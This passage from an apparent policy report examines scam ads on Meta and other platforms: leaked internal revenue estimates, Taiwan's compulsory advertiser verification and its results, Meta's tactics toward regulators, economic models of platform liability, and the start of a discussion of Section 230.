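Outsiders did some of the detection. SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) cites an estimate by Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group, that Meta took down about 5.9 million ads in 2025 after the group's reports. EU law gives priority to the group's reports of illegal content, which covered illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities as well as fraud. If Meta's total includes all of these ads, the group's reports led to about one removal in 27.

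Regular reporting on scam ads began in March 2026 with Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The report gave only the number of scam ads removed and the share Meta had found before anyone reported them, and promised fuller data later. It did not estimate their *prevalence*, the share of views that goes to violating material, as it did for violent and graphic content (0.15% to 0.16% on Facebook). Outsiders could use prevalence, or the share of revenue from scam ads, to check Meta's progress toward its internal targets. They can't use the removal count for this because it rises both when Meta catches more scams and when scammers submit more ads.

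### How typical Meta is

Other ad platforms face the same basic conflict, but it is much less certain that they resolve it as Meta did. The available comparisons suggest that Meta was unusually tolerant. In April 2025, Meta's staff studied forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate its Chinese business, found TikTok stricter and reported that Google required thorough identity checks. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. The 54% includes losses from free posts and messages as well as ads.

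These comparisons are reasons not to apply Meta's 10.1%, or even Amin's 3% to 4%, to the rest of the industry. Google and TikTok may also have revenue limits on enforcement, but nobody has published equivalent internal documents from either company. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes how common scams are on its service. It compares Google's removal of 415 million scam ads in 2024 with Meta's 134 million in most of 2025, and takes the gap as a sign that Meta was doing worse. But Google may receive more scam ads or count them differently.

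The documents are also incomplete. Stone called them "a selective view", and Reuters's sources may have chosen those that reflected worst on Meta. Some contain proposals or the opinions of individual employees. Still, Meta has disputed the interpretation of many of the figures but has not denied that its staff produced them, and Amin's later estimate supports the order of magnitude. Stone said Meta had made the 10.1% estimate to justify planned spending on enforcement. A platform that never estimated its income from scams would have no such figure to leak, so the absence of similar leaks elsewhere is weak evidence that other platforms earn less. After the Commission announced its findings, the European consumer group BEUC asked it to investigate other large platforms, according to ABC News.

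## Checking who the advertiser is

Banning a fraudulent advertiser achieves little if the same person can open a new account the same day. A customer can buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram with only a user account, which requires a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. Meta does not always check whether these details are true. *Advertiser verification* means checking an advertiser's legal identity before its ads can run. Nearly all the evidence on how well it works concerns scam ads, and most of it comes from Meta's internal documents and from Taiwan, which made verification compulsory.

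### What a check adds to a ban

For US political ads, Meta has required a valid identity document and a confirmed US address since 2018. Taiwan accepts several methods, including digital signatures and a comparison with the advertiser's bank account, and expects stronger checks on riskier advertisers, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. These checks show whose identity is behind an account but don't examine the ad or the product.

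Verification makes it more expensive to return after a ban. Suppose a fraudster's ads earn $100 a day and the platform closes each account after three days. If a new account costs $5, the fraudster makes $295 on each one. If verification raises that cost to $200 because the fraudster has to buy or borrow someone's identity, the profit falls to $100, which may still be worth the trouble. But if the platform also closes accounts within a day, the fraudster loses $100 on each one and stops. Verification therefore deters more fraud when detection is fast. Meta's Andy Stone similarly told Reuters that verification "works best in concert with other, higher-impact tools".

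### How far Google and Meta have gone

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. In Australia, 98% of the ads people saw in 2025 came from verified advertisers, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

Meta usually reports the share of its revenue that comes from verified advertisers, which was 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. Meta (2026) announced in March that it aimed to raise this share to 90% by the end of the year. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said in November that 50% of the company's advertisers were verified.

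Google's 90% and Meta's 90% are not comparable, because Meta's is a share of revenue and a few large companies account for much of an ad platform's revenue. In 2024 the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu together spent an average of $17 million a day with Meta, or nearly 4% of its revenue. Verifying those two would have raised Meta's figure by almost four points without reducing fraud, since the internal documents did not list them as sources of fraud.

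New accounts are the greater risk. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that seven in ten newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or products it considered "low quality". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company regularly shuts down such accounts, sometimes on their first day.

Meta says that the advertisers it leaves unverified will be low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. Asked why the goal was not 100%, the company said that verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach", according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. The 10% of revenue that could still come from unverified advertisers is more than $20 billion a year, which exceeds the disputed $16 billion estimate of Meta's income from scams and banned goods. Meta could meet the target with most of the fraud still in place, so the target's value depends on how well Meta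 can tell low-risk businesses from criminals posing as them.

### What it would cost Meta

Meta's staff estimated that implementing verification for every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of total revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is $7.9 billion a year, so the lost revenue could soon exceed the cost of verification. The documents, which Reuters described in articles republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, also show that Meta believed it could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks.

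Unverified advertisers brought in 45% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Meta's staff expected that verifying every advertiser would reduce total revenue by at most 4.8%. If that estimate is also for 2024, they expected to keep at least 89% of the income from unverified advertisers. The lost income would include money from fraudsters and from honest businesses that found verification too tedious.

A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, which one document described as too expensive. Stone said that Meta rejected the company because its process took too long. Managers also feared that if Meta verified everyone, fewer customers would buy Verified for Business, which costs up to $349.99 a month and includes an identity check and a badge.

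### Taiwan's experiment

Taiwan is the closest thing to a *natural experiment*, in which an outside event changes conditions in one place but not elsewhere. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, it ordered social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and the government was dissatisfied with what followed. A broader law of July 2024, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, required Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging company LINE to verify everyone who places or pays for an ad, starting January 1, 2025.

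Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had told the company it would have to pay $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Before the new rules, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, violated its policies on false advertising or banned products. These figures imply total ad sales there of about $1.9 billion a year, which about 10,600 fines would have equaled. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers. Because the total fine rises with the number of such ads, Meta could not cover it by selling more of them, as it could with a single settlement.

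The published results differ widely:

| Measure | Who measured it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads after mandatory verification | Meta, in Taiwan and Singapore | Down by up to 29% |
| Investment scam ads | Taiwan's government, late 2025 | Down 96% |
| Ads impersonating someone | Taiwan's government, late 2025 | Down 94% |
| Losses from fake investments | Taiwan's police, since August 2024 | Down more than 70% |

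The police figure appears in Mashdigi's *Meta removed 7.8 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*.

### Why the results differ

Meta tested the immediate effect of one measure on all scam ads, while Taiwan's government counted two kinds of ad after about a year of introducing many measures. The government built an AI system to scan ads, opened a portal where the public could report them, and required platforms to remove a suspected scam ad within 24 hours of an official notice. A platform that misses this deadline can be liable, together with the advertiser, for victims' losses. Taiwan's wider campaign against fraud also targeted suspicious bank accounts, according to *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*. The official percentages show the effect of the whole program, so they cannot be credited to verification alone.

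The government's baseline also makes its results look better than they are, though probably not by much. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs compares current numbers with the worst week of 2024, when its scans found 77,484 high-risk investment ads. In June 2026 the average was about 388 a week, a fall of more than 99%. Even if an ordinary week in 2024 had only a tenth as many ads as the worst one, the fall would still be 95%.

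A more serious problem is that the ministry counts only what its scans can recognize. According to its September 2026 account, platforms train their own detection systems on the fraud patterns it reports. Ads that resemble known scams are therefore the most likely to disappear, while scammers who change their methods may escape both the platforms' detection and the official count.

Scammers were still trying to place millions of ads in Taiwan a year and a half after advertiser verification became compulsory. *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026) reports that Meta removed more than 3.1 million scam ads there between January and mid-July 2026. That is about 480,000 a month, up from roughly 355,000 a month between March 2024 and the end of 2025. Better detection could explain the increase.

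Another of Meta's analyses may help explain why its estimate is so much lower. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If this compares the total number of ads, a third of the problematic ads came from advertisers whom verification would not have removed.

### Small fines after a large threat

In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, roughly what it would have owed for three unverified scam ads at the threatened rate. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the first fine, in May, was NT$1 million for two ads that did not show who had placed and paid for them. A fine of NT$15 million followed for 23 similar cases, and another of NT$2.5 million for removing ads too late. Meta had complied with the main demand, so these fines were for lesser failures, and the threat could be effective even though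 the government hardly used it.

Critics in Taiwan saw the small fines as weak enforcement. Between June 18 and July 14, 2025, Taipei's city government notified Meta of 1,763 infractions, 77 of them for late removal. The NT$2.5 million fine comes to about $1,060 for each late removal. In September 2026 opposition legislators complained that fines averaged NT$31,000 a case, or about $1,000, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢*. The month before, the ministry had fined Meta twice more, NT$5 million each time. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of cases on time, SETN reported.

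### Where the blocked ads went

Meta recovered much of the revenue that verification cost it in Taiwan by showing the blocked ads to people elsewhere. Advertisers can choose several countries for one campaign, and Meta's software divides the budget among them. When Taiwan became unavailable, the software spent the money in the remaining countries. A March 2025 document noted that revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted" and that the same would apply to harm.

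A scam campaign might spend $400 a day in Taiwan and $300 each in Japan and Australia. If a rule in Taiwan blocks it there, Meta's ad software may spend $500 in each of the other two. Taiwan would record a complete success and Meta would still earn $1,000 a day, but spending on Japanese and Australian viewers would rise by two thirds. If Japan then adopts the same rule, Australia could receive the whole $1,000, unless too few Australians are worth paying to reach.

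The 29% fall in Meta's tests therefore overstates the worldwide reduction in harm. If 80% of the blocked ads reappeared in other countries, the net reduction would be about 6% of Taiwan's previous total. Reuters did not report what share actually reappeared.

A country can still protect its own residents by acting alone, but some of the ads then move to its neighbors. Those neighbors have more reason to adopt the same rule. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned of this, though Reuters could not establish whether he saw them. The ads move because Meta applied verification according to the viewer's location. A rule that made Meta stop an unverified advertiser's campaign everywhere would prevent this, but one country would have difficulty enforcing it for ads shown abroad. If several countries acted together, Meta's software would have fewer places to send the ads.

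Fraudsters can also move from one platform to another. Taiwan's law limits this by covering four large platforms at once. The United States has no standard check across platforms, and the campaign group Check My Ads argues that scam advertisers switch platforms as a result, according to Newsroom America's *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026).

### Meta's playbook for regulators

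Meta's documents describe its position on universal advertiser verification as "reactive only", meaning that the company would accept it where lawmakers required it. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would soon require it. Japanese officials had been judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta's staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found no scam ads for four days in a row. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not make verification compulsory.

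Stone said this was not misleading because Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions did protect some users. But suppose Meta is running 10,000 scam ads and the officials' searches would find 500 of them. Deleting those 500 reduces the total by only 5%, but the officials' searches then find none. The searches were a useful test only while Meta treated the ads they found like any others, and the staff's stated aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

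Meta added the method to what it called a "general global playbook", which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Under the playbook, Meta should offer voluntary verification about a year before a government is likely to act, and ask for time to see whether it works. Six months later, it should require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still makes verification compulsory for all advertisers, Meta should ask for an extension. Stone denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

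In Hong Kong, Meta staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, which Google also signed. A Meta lobbyist wrote in July 2025 that the negotiations had removed a requirement that platforms verify financial advertisers. Google said it had joined voluntarily. The Hong Kong regulators said they had no power to require verification.

A Meta strategy document from November 2024 proposed promising to verify all advertisers, partly to negotiate better with lawmakers and partly so that Meta could set its own timetable and definitions. The company planned to announce the promise in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then canceled it. Its later 90% target is a partial return to the idea.

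On August 27, 2026, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million for carrying fraudulent ads, as Xinhua reported in *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026). Two days later, iMagazine's *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot* (2026) reported that Meta was introducing verification for financial ads in Poland. In its preliminary findings of December 3, the Commission named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to fix the problem.

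### What a verified name leaves out

Verifying advertisers' identities does not always keep out harmful software. Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers when an ad for the fake Node.js installer ran under a verified name in 2026. Hijacked accounts like those Bitdefender found also pass an identity check. Checking the person who logs in, or repeating the check when an account suddenly starts advertising software, would help more than checking the owner once.

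When an advertiser rents someone else's account, the platform may know who owns the account without knowing who wrote the ad. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters rented access to accounts held by Chinese agencies. He gave the resellers his real name and told them he wanted to run banned ads. His ads offered a 10% weekly return and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, where verification was compulsory. Taiwan's law also requires platforms to identify whoever pays for an ad, which makes it harder to hide behind an agency.

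A shell company can pass a check of its registration papers because the papers are real. The majority owner of Beijing Tengze, the large advertiser whose listed address did not exist, also controlled a Shenzhen company that Chinese records still listed as active. Reporters found its office empty. Propellerfish, the consultancy Meta hired, reported that fraudsters also used AI to generate false documents. In September 2026, well after verification became compulsory, Taiwan's ministry was still asking platforms to strengthen blacklists and trace related accounts to keep offenders from returning.

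Verification also burdens honest small advertisers. If a platform passed on a $20 fee, a bakery spending $50 on its first campaign would pay 40% more, while a company spending $50,000 would pay 0.04% more. A developer who works from home on a free program may also be reluctant to publish a legal name beside every ad. Taiwan partly accommodates this by letting a platform name only the person who placed the ad or the person who paid for it, if the platform has verified both and considers them low-risk. Exempting small advertisers would remove these burdens, but fraudsters also open new accounts with small budgets after a ban.

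## When making an intermediary liable reduces harm

Taiwan got Meta to verify its advertisers by making refusal unprofitable. Lawmakers elsewhere could put similar pressure on ad platforms by making them pay for some of the harm their advertisers cause. Economists and lawyers have worked out when such liability reduces harm and when it mostly drives honest advertisers away. Nearly all of this work is theoretical and is about harmful businesses or content in general, though one early essay is about malicious software.

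### When the offender cannot pay

If courts could always find the person behind a harmful ad and make them pay for the whole loss, fraud would be unprofitable and there would be little reason to hold the platform liable too. Hua and Spier reach this conclusion in *Holding Platforms Liable* (2024), using a mathematical model of a platform that connects businesses with users.

The offender often cannot be found or is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay what a court would order. According to Hua and Spier, Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people with limited assets engage in risky activities too often and take too little care. A fraudster with $5,000 that a court could seize risks losing the same $5,000 whether they steal $10,000 or $10 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to steal less.

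In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) applied this reasoning to malicious software. They argued that people who write viruses are almost impossible to trace, and that those the police do find can rarely pay for the damage. Internet service providers, however, control the gateway through which the code reaches everyone else. Lichtman and Posner therefore wanted the law to hold providers partly responsible when subscribers create or spread such code, much as it makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. They took no position on whether providers should pay for all the harm or only when they had been careless.

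An ad platform is in some ways a better candidate for liability than an internet provider, because it reviews each ad and charges for it. But an internet provider carries all of a subscriber's traffic, while a platform may not see what users do after they click an ad.

Kraakman (1986) named this kind of responsibility *gatekeeper liability* in *Gatekeepers*. It falls on private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Google can disrupt the seller of a fake PDF reader by refusing the ad. An exchange that receives the same ad through three resellers may be able to do so only by cutting off a reseller and that reseller's honest customers.

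ICLE, a law and economics research center, similarly argues for holding intermediaries accountable when they are the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That may well be the platform for a fake download advertised on a search page, but it may be the browser maker for an ad that silently exploits a browser flaw.

### A platform's calculation and society's

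Suppose that a platform earns $10,000 from an advertiser. Let *p* be the probability that the advertiser is a fraud, *H* the victims' loss if it is, and *q* the chance that the platform will have to pay for that loss. If the platform cares only about its own money, it keeps the advertiser while

$10,000 > *p* × *q* × *H*

*q* is low if victims don't connect their loss with the ad, if the law protects the platform, or if suing costs more than a victim could recover. In the ban threshold formula, *q* × *H* is the part of the platform's cost from a missed fraud that comes from legal liability.

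Now let *H* be $50,000. If the advertiser is honest, its ads are worth the $10,000 it pays plus a further $20,000 to its customers and itself. If it is a fraud, society gains nothing from the platform's $10,000, because that money came from the victims. The expected social gain from keeping the advertiser is therefore

(1 − *p*) × $30,000 − *p* × $50,000

which is positive as long as the probability of fraud is below 37.5%.

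A platform should remove an advertiser with a 60% chance of being a fraud, since keeping it costs society $18,000 on average. But if the platform has only a 10% chance of having to pay, its expected cost is $3,000, so it keeps the advertiser and the $10,000 in revenue.

Liability can also be too strong. An advertiser with a 25% chance of being a fraud is worth keeping, because the expected social gain is $10,000. But if the platform is certain to pay for every fraud, its expected cost is $12,500, more than it earns, so it removes the advertiser.

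With these numbers, a platform with less than a 20% chance of paying would keep an advertiser it knew to be a fraud. Meta made a similar calculation when it compared expected fines with revenue from scam ads. At a 53% chance of paying, the platform would remove advertisers with more than a 37.5% chance of being frauds, which is also the best threshold for society. At a 100% chance of paying, the threshold would fall to 20%. That would be best for society only if an honest advertiser were worth $2,500 more than it pays the platform, instead of $20,000 more. The best level of liability therefore depends on how much an honest advertiser is worth to people other than the platform.

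### Checking before deciding

The platform can also investigate the advertiser. In *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*, Grimmelmann and Zhang (2023) let a platform pay for an investigation that settles whether an item is harmful. Suppose this costs $1,000 per advertiser. Under full liability, the platform would lose $2,500 on average by keeping the advertiser with a 25% chance of fraud, and earn nothing by removing it. If it investigates, it has a 75% chance of finding an honest customer worth $10,000 to the platform, so it expects to make $6,500 after paying for the investigation. Society gains $21,500 on average, more than twice what it gains if the platform keeps the advertiser without investigating.

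When the platform faces little liability, it expects to earn less if it makes the same check. With a 10% chance of having to pay, it expects $7,000 from keeping an advertiser that is 60% likely to be a fraud, but only $3,000 from investigating the advertiser and removing it if it is a fraud.

Liability can do more good by making platforms investigate suspicious advertisers than by making them remove all of them, provided that checks are cheap and reliable. If checking an advertiser with a 25% chance of being harmful cost more than $7,500, a fully liable platform would remove it unchecked, although society would still benefit from any check costing less than $12,500. Some checks also fail to settle whether an advertiser is harmful. Running dormant software like TamperedChef would not have exposed it, so an investigator would have had to look into its makers instead.

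### What the formal models assume

In Hua and Spier's model, a platform charges every business the same price for each interaction with a user, such as showing an ad. Some businesses are safe and others harmful, and the harmful ones gain more per interaction. The platform has a monopoly, its checks never block a safe business by mistake, and lawsuits cost nothing. Hua and Spier relax these last assumptions in extensions to the model.

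A liable platform can respond by raising its price or by checking businesses more. A higher price drives out harmful businesses only if they are less willing to pay than safe ones, which requires them to face substantial liability themselves. Harmful businesses with too little money to pay damages can outbid safe ones, so the platform has to find and block them.

In this model, the platform should often pay only part of the loss that the offender leaves unpaid. Suppose that a harmful advertiser gains $30 from an interaction and has a 50% chance of causing a $100 loss, while a safe advertiser gains $20 and has a 10% chance of causing the same loss. Neither can pay damages. The platform charges $20, the most a safe advertiser will accept. Blocking a harmful interaction prevents an expected loss of $50 but eliminates the advertiser's $30 gain, so society is $20 better off. A platform liable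 for the full loss would save $50 and give up its $20 fee. Its net saving of $30 would exceed society's gain, so it would spend too much on checks. If it had to pay only $80 of each $100 loss, its net saving would be $20, equal to society's gain.

This result counts the harmful advertiser's gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a careless seller of a useful product but not for a thief, whose gain is the victim's money. If the $30 gain is left out, blocking the interaction is worth $50 to society. Even a fully liable platform saves only $30 by blocking it, so it would check too little. Hua and Spier's model therefore supports at least full liability for infostealers and fake investments.

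They also assume that the platform cannot charge suspect businesses more than others. If it could, they note, it would have more reason to keep harmful businesses, and the law would need to impose greater liability to offset this. Meta's penalty bids are a charge of this kind.

Liability is less useful where users choose whether to deal with a business, as on a shopping site. Buyers who expect dangerous goods pay less or stay away, which already hurts the platform. If buyers could see how carefully the platform checks its sellers and took all the harm into account, liability would be unnecessary. The victims of a fake PDF editor choose to install it, but they don't know what it will do and can't see how Google screened the ad, so this argument does little to justify exempting ad platforms from liability.

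Hua and Spier disagree with Grimmelmann and Zhang about what platforms' mistakes imply for liability. Hua and Spier argue that false alarms are a reason for the same liability or more, because a platform that loses revenue whenever it blocks a safe business is already reluctant to check. Grimmelmann and Zhang prove that *strict liability*, under which a platform pays for harm however careful it was, always leads the platform to remove too much.

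Hua and Spier's model differs from Grimmelmann and Zhang's mainly in how much of an honest business's value the platform collects. When offenders are judgment-proof, Hua and Spier's platform charges safe advertisers everything they gain, so it loses as much from a mistaken ban as society does. Grimmelmann and Zhang assume that all content benefits society more than it earns the platform, and that the platform cannot be sure which content is harmful. They show that strict liability would work well if either condition did not hold.

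Ad auctions fall in between. An honest company with weak rivals pays little for its ads and keeps much of their value. But if several honest companies bid almost as much, society loses little when the platform wrongly removes one, since another takes its place. Grimmelmann and Zhang expect large outside benefits mainly because people pass on what they read and watch, which is less true of ads. Their proof also assumes that content becomes less profitable as it becomes more likely to be harmful, but fraudsters may pay more for an ad than honest companies do.

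*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) considers products that copy other sellers' inventions. According to slides presenting the paper, the platform is a monopoly marketplace that takes a commission and can remove only products that actually infringe. In the model, liability can raise or lower the commission, depending on how screening affects the volume of sales, and can encourage or discourage innovation. If it discourages innovation, everyone in the model is worse off, including buyers. The closest parallel in advertising is a software maker that buys ads on the same platform as its impostors. Liability would help the software maker by removing the impostors, but might also raise what it pays for ads.

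Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2020), in *Rethinking liability rules for online hosting platforms*, argue that platforms left to themselves may not monitor as well as they should, because they don't bear all the consequences and don't have all the information. In *Liability of online hosting platforms*, de Streel and his colleagues recommend adding strict co-regulation or self-regulation to the ordinary liability rules for the gravest material, such as terrorist content and child pornography. Harmful software may be grave enough to justify this too, but it's harder to recognize, because an ad for a PDF reader looks the same whether or not the file is infected.

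### Comparing legal instruments

Different legal rules change different parts of the platform's calculation. The table applies them to the two advertisers above. The platform should remove the one with a 60% chance of fraud and keep the one with a 25% chance. Each advertiser runs a single ad, the platform cannot investigate, and no other advertiser would buy the space.

| Rule | What the platform pays | 60% chance of fraud | 25% chance of fraud |
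|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 10% chance of paying | The victims' loss | Keeps | Keeps |
| Strict liability, certain to pay | The victims' loss | Removes | Removes |
| Negligence, with the line at 37.5% and certain enforcement | The victims' loss, if it kept an advertiser above the line | Removes | Keeps |
| Notice and removal | The victims' loss, if it ignored a report | Keeps until someone reports the ad | Keeps until someone reports the ad |
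| Fine of $180,000 per fraudulent ad, 10% chance of detection | The fine | Removes | Keeps |
| Surrender of profits, certain detection | The $10,000 earned from a fraud | Keeps | Keeps |
| Reimbursement of half the loss, certain to pay | $25,000 per fraud | Removes | Keeps |

*Negligence* makes the platform pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under one common test, a platform is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Skipping a $1,000 check on an advertiser with a 25% chance of causing a $50,000 loss would be negligent, because the expected loss is $12,500. The table makes negligence look better than it is by assuming that the court knows where to draw the line. Grimmelmann and Zhang point out that the rule works much like strict liability if the court draws the line too low, and like immunity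 if it draws it too high. The court or regulator must also learn what the platform did. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), which is about false information on social media, makes this requirement explicit. It is a serious obstacle for advertising, given that Meta's 95% threshold became public only through a leak.

Some proposals combine negligence with immunity by protecting a platform from all claims as long as its overall efforts are reasonable. The incentives are similar to those under ordinary negligence, but a platform that falls slightly short can suddenly owe damages on every claim. Grimmelmann and Zhang therefore expect uncertainty about the standard to make platforms remove too much content.

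Under *notice and removal*, the platform is liable only if it leaves an item up after someone reports it. The platform doesn't have to search for harmful items itself, which makes sense when someone else can recognize the harm more easily, such as a software maker that finds its name on a fake download ad. The rule works poorly for TamperedChef, because its victims had nothing to report for eight weeks.

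A fine per ad doesn't depend on victims finding a lawyer, and a large one can make up for poor detection. In the table, a platform that keeps an advertiser with a 60% chance of fraud pays $10,800 on average if fraud has a 10% chance of drawing a $180,000 fine, the amount Taiwan threatened. But a flat fine is the same whether an ad's victims lost $500 or $5 million, and they get none of it unless the law passes the money on to them.

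Making a platform give up its profits from fraud has the weakest effect on uncertain cases. Suppose a platform makes $10,000 from an advertiser with a 60% chance of being a fraud. It returns the $10,000 if the advertiser is a fraud and keeps it otherwise, so even with perfect detection it expects to keep $4,000. Unless it could sell the space to someone else, it loses nothing by taking the risk. If an honest advertiser would pay $8,000 for the same space, the platform would do better to remove the suspect. This remedy therefore works best when detection is reliable and replacement ads are plentiful, or when combined with a penalty, as in Rhode Island's suit against Meta.

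Reimbursing victims without a lawsuit raises *q* directly and is the only instrument designed mainly to get victims their money back. Full reimbursement has the same effect as strict liability with certain payment, so the platform removes the advertiser with a 25% chance of fraud unless it can check that advertiser cheaply. Reimbursing half the loss moves the platform's removal threshold to a 40% chance of fraud, close to the best threshold.

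Partial reimbursement also leaves victims, or the banks that share the loss, with a reason to be careful. Lichtman and Posner answered a similar concern, that making internet providers liable might make users less likely to protect their own computers. They noted that pedestrians can also avoid accidents by looking before they cross, but nobody concludes that drivers should be immune from liability. Courts can instead reduce the compensation of people who were careless.

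### Over-removal

Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002) argued that full liability would make internet providers censor too much, because their interests differ from those of their users. An honest advertiser with unusual software is in the same position as the advertiser with a 25% chance of fraud. The platform would bear the whole loss if the software turned out to be harmful, but receive only part of the benefit if it didn't.

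Lichtman and Posner accepted that providers might exclude too many people but rejected immunity as the remedy. Cities enforce the health code even against restaurants whose crowds benefit their neighbors. Lichtman and Posner preferred a tax break or subsidy to keep marginal subscribers online. A subsidy for Google or Meta would be hard to defend, but cheaper checks and quicker appeals could serve the same purpose by making wrongful bans rarer and less harmful.

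The best-known empirical tests, summarized by Grimmelmann and Zhang, concern copyright, where US law has long used notice and removal. In 2005, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found that a third of the removal notices they studied raised doubts about whether any infringement had occurred, that most were sent for competitive purposes, and that very few of the people affected replied. In a later survey of 1,296 people, Jonathon Penney found that only 34% would challenge a removal they believed was wrong.

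These studies show that companies misuse notices and that people often let mistakes stand. They don't show how much harm the notices prevented, and they are not about ads. Advertisers may be less likely to let mistakes stand, since someone whose sales have stopped has a stronger reason to object than someone whose video has disappeared. The finding that companies misuse notices against competitors applies more readily to ads, because a software company could report a rival's ad as malware.

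Grimmelmann and Zhang explain why people are likely to misuse notices. If sending a notice takes almost no money or effort, people send them without investigating, and the platform learns little from any one notice. But the platform is liable if it ignores a notice that proves correct, so it removes nearly everything reported, and the rule works much like strict liability. Lawmakers can make notices more informative by requiring evidence, penalizing false notices, or giving priority to notices from organizations with a record of accuracy, as the European Union does.

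Taiwan's results provide little evidence of how much liability leads platforms to reject honest advertisers, because they cover only scam ads and victims' losses.

### Small platforms

Duties designed for the largest companies can overwhelm small ones. Tushnet (2023), in *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium*, criticized the European Union's Digital Services Act for this. She works with the nonprofit behind Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site with about two billion page views a month and a budget of well under a million dollars. She said the law requires the same procedures for removing a one-word comment as for removing an hour-long video, which favors large companies over newcomers.

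Her example concerns users' posts, and the Archive doesn't seek advertisers, but a fixed duty has the same effect on companies that do. A compliance system costing $500,000 a year would take 5% of the revenue of an ad network that earns $10 million and a negligible share of Meta's. Liability for actual losses is more proportionate to a company's size, because a network that carries few ads can cause only limited harm.

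Exempting small companies would also be a problem, because most of the networks with high rates of malicious ads in Zarras and colleagues' study were small. A small network may also be unable to pay for the harm it spreads. If it has $1 million and its ads cause $20 million in losses, it is judgment-proof, like the fraudster, and only a larger company further up the chain can cover the rest. Making the exchange share liability for its resellers would give it a reason to vet them, but might also lead it to drop honest small networks that are too expensive to check.

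### The incentive not to look

A rule that makes platforms liable only for what they know can discourage them from finding out. Suppose that a platform must pay in full for frauds it knew about but has only a 10% chance of paying for the others. If it doesn't check an advertiser that has a 60% chance of being a fraud, it expects to make $7,000. If it spends $1,000 to check and removes the advertiser when it finds fraud, it expects to make $3,000.

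The problem is worse if screening itself makes a platform liable for everything it misses. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that a platform may then do best by not screening at all, even for the content it most wants to remove. The US Congress wrote Section 230 partly to prevent this.

Internal estimates of income from scams carry a similar risk. Now that Rhode Island is using Meta's leaked documents against the company, other companies' lawyers may advise against producing such estimates. There is no public evidence that any platform has stopped producing them.

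Lawmakers can remove the incentive to stay ignorant of fraud without giving platforms full immunity. If the platform in the example were liable for any fraud that a reasonable check would have found, skipping the $1,000 check would cost it $30,000 in expected damages, so checking would be its best choice. Requiring platforms to publish how many scam ads users see would also help, because they would have to collect evidence they could otherwise avoid.

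## Liability for harmful ads in United States law

A platform that does not expect to pay for losses from harmful ads will keep advertisers that it should remove, and platforms in the United States have rarely had to pay. Courts dismiss many suits under Section 230 before looking at the evidence, and plaintiffs who avoid dismissal must still prove that the platform is responsible for someone else's fraud. Almost every case so far has been about scam ads, not harmful software.

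### What Section 230 protects

US law traditionally held publishers responsible for whatever they printed, but held distributors such as bookstores responsible only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the material was unlawful. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's libelous message because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. A service that removed nothing would have been safer, and Congress passed Section 230 the next year to end that incentive not to moderate.

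Under the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), Section 230 protects a defendant if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the material, and someone else provided that material. Nobody disputes that Facebook and Google provide such services, so the arguments are about whether a claim treats the platform as a publisher and whether the ad was entirely the advertiser's work.

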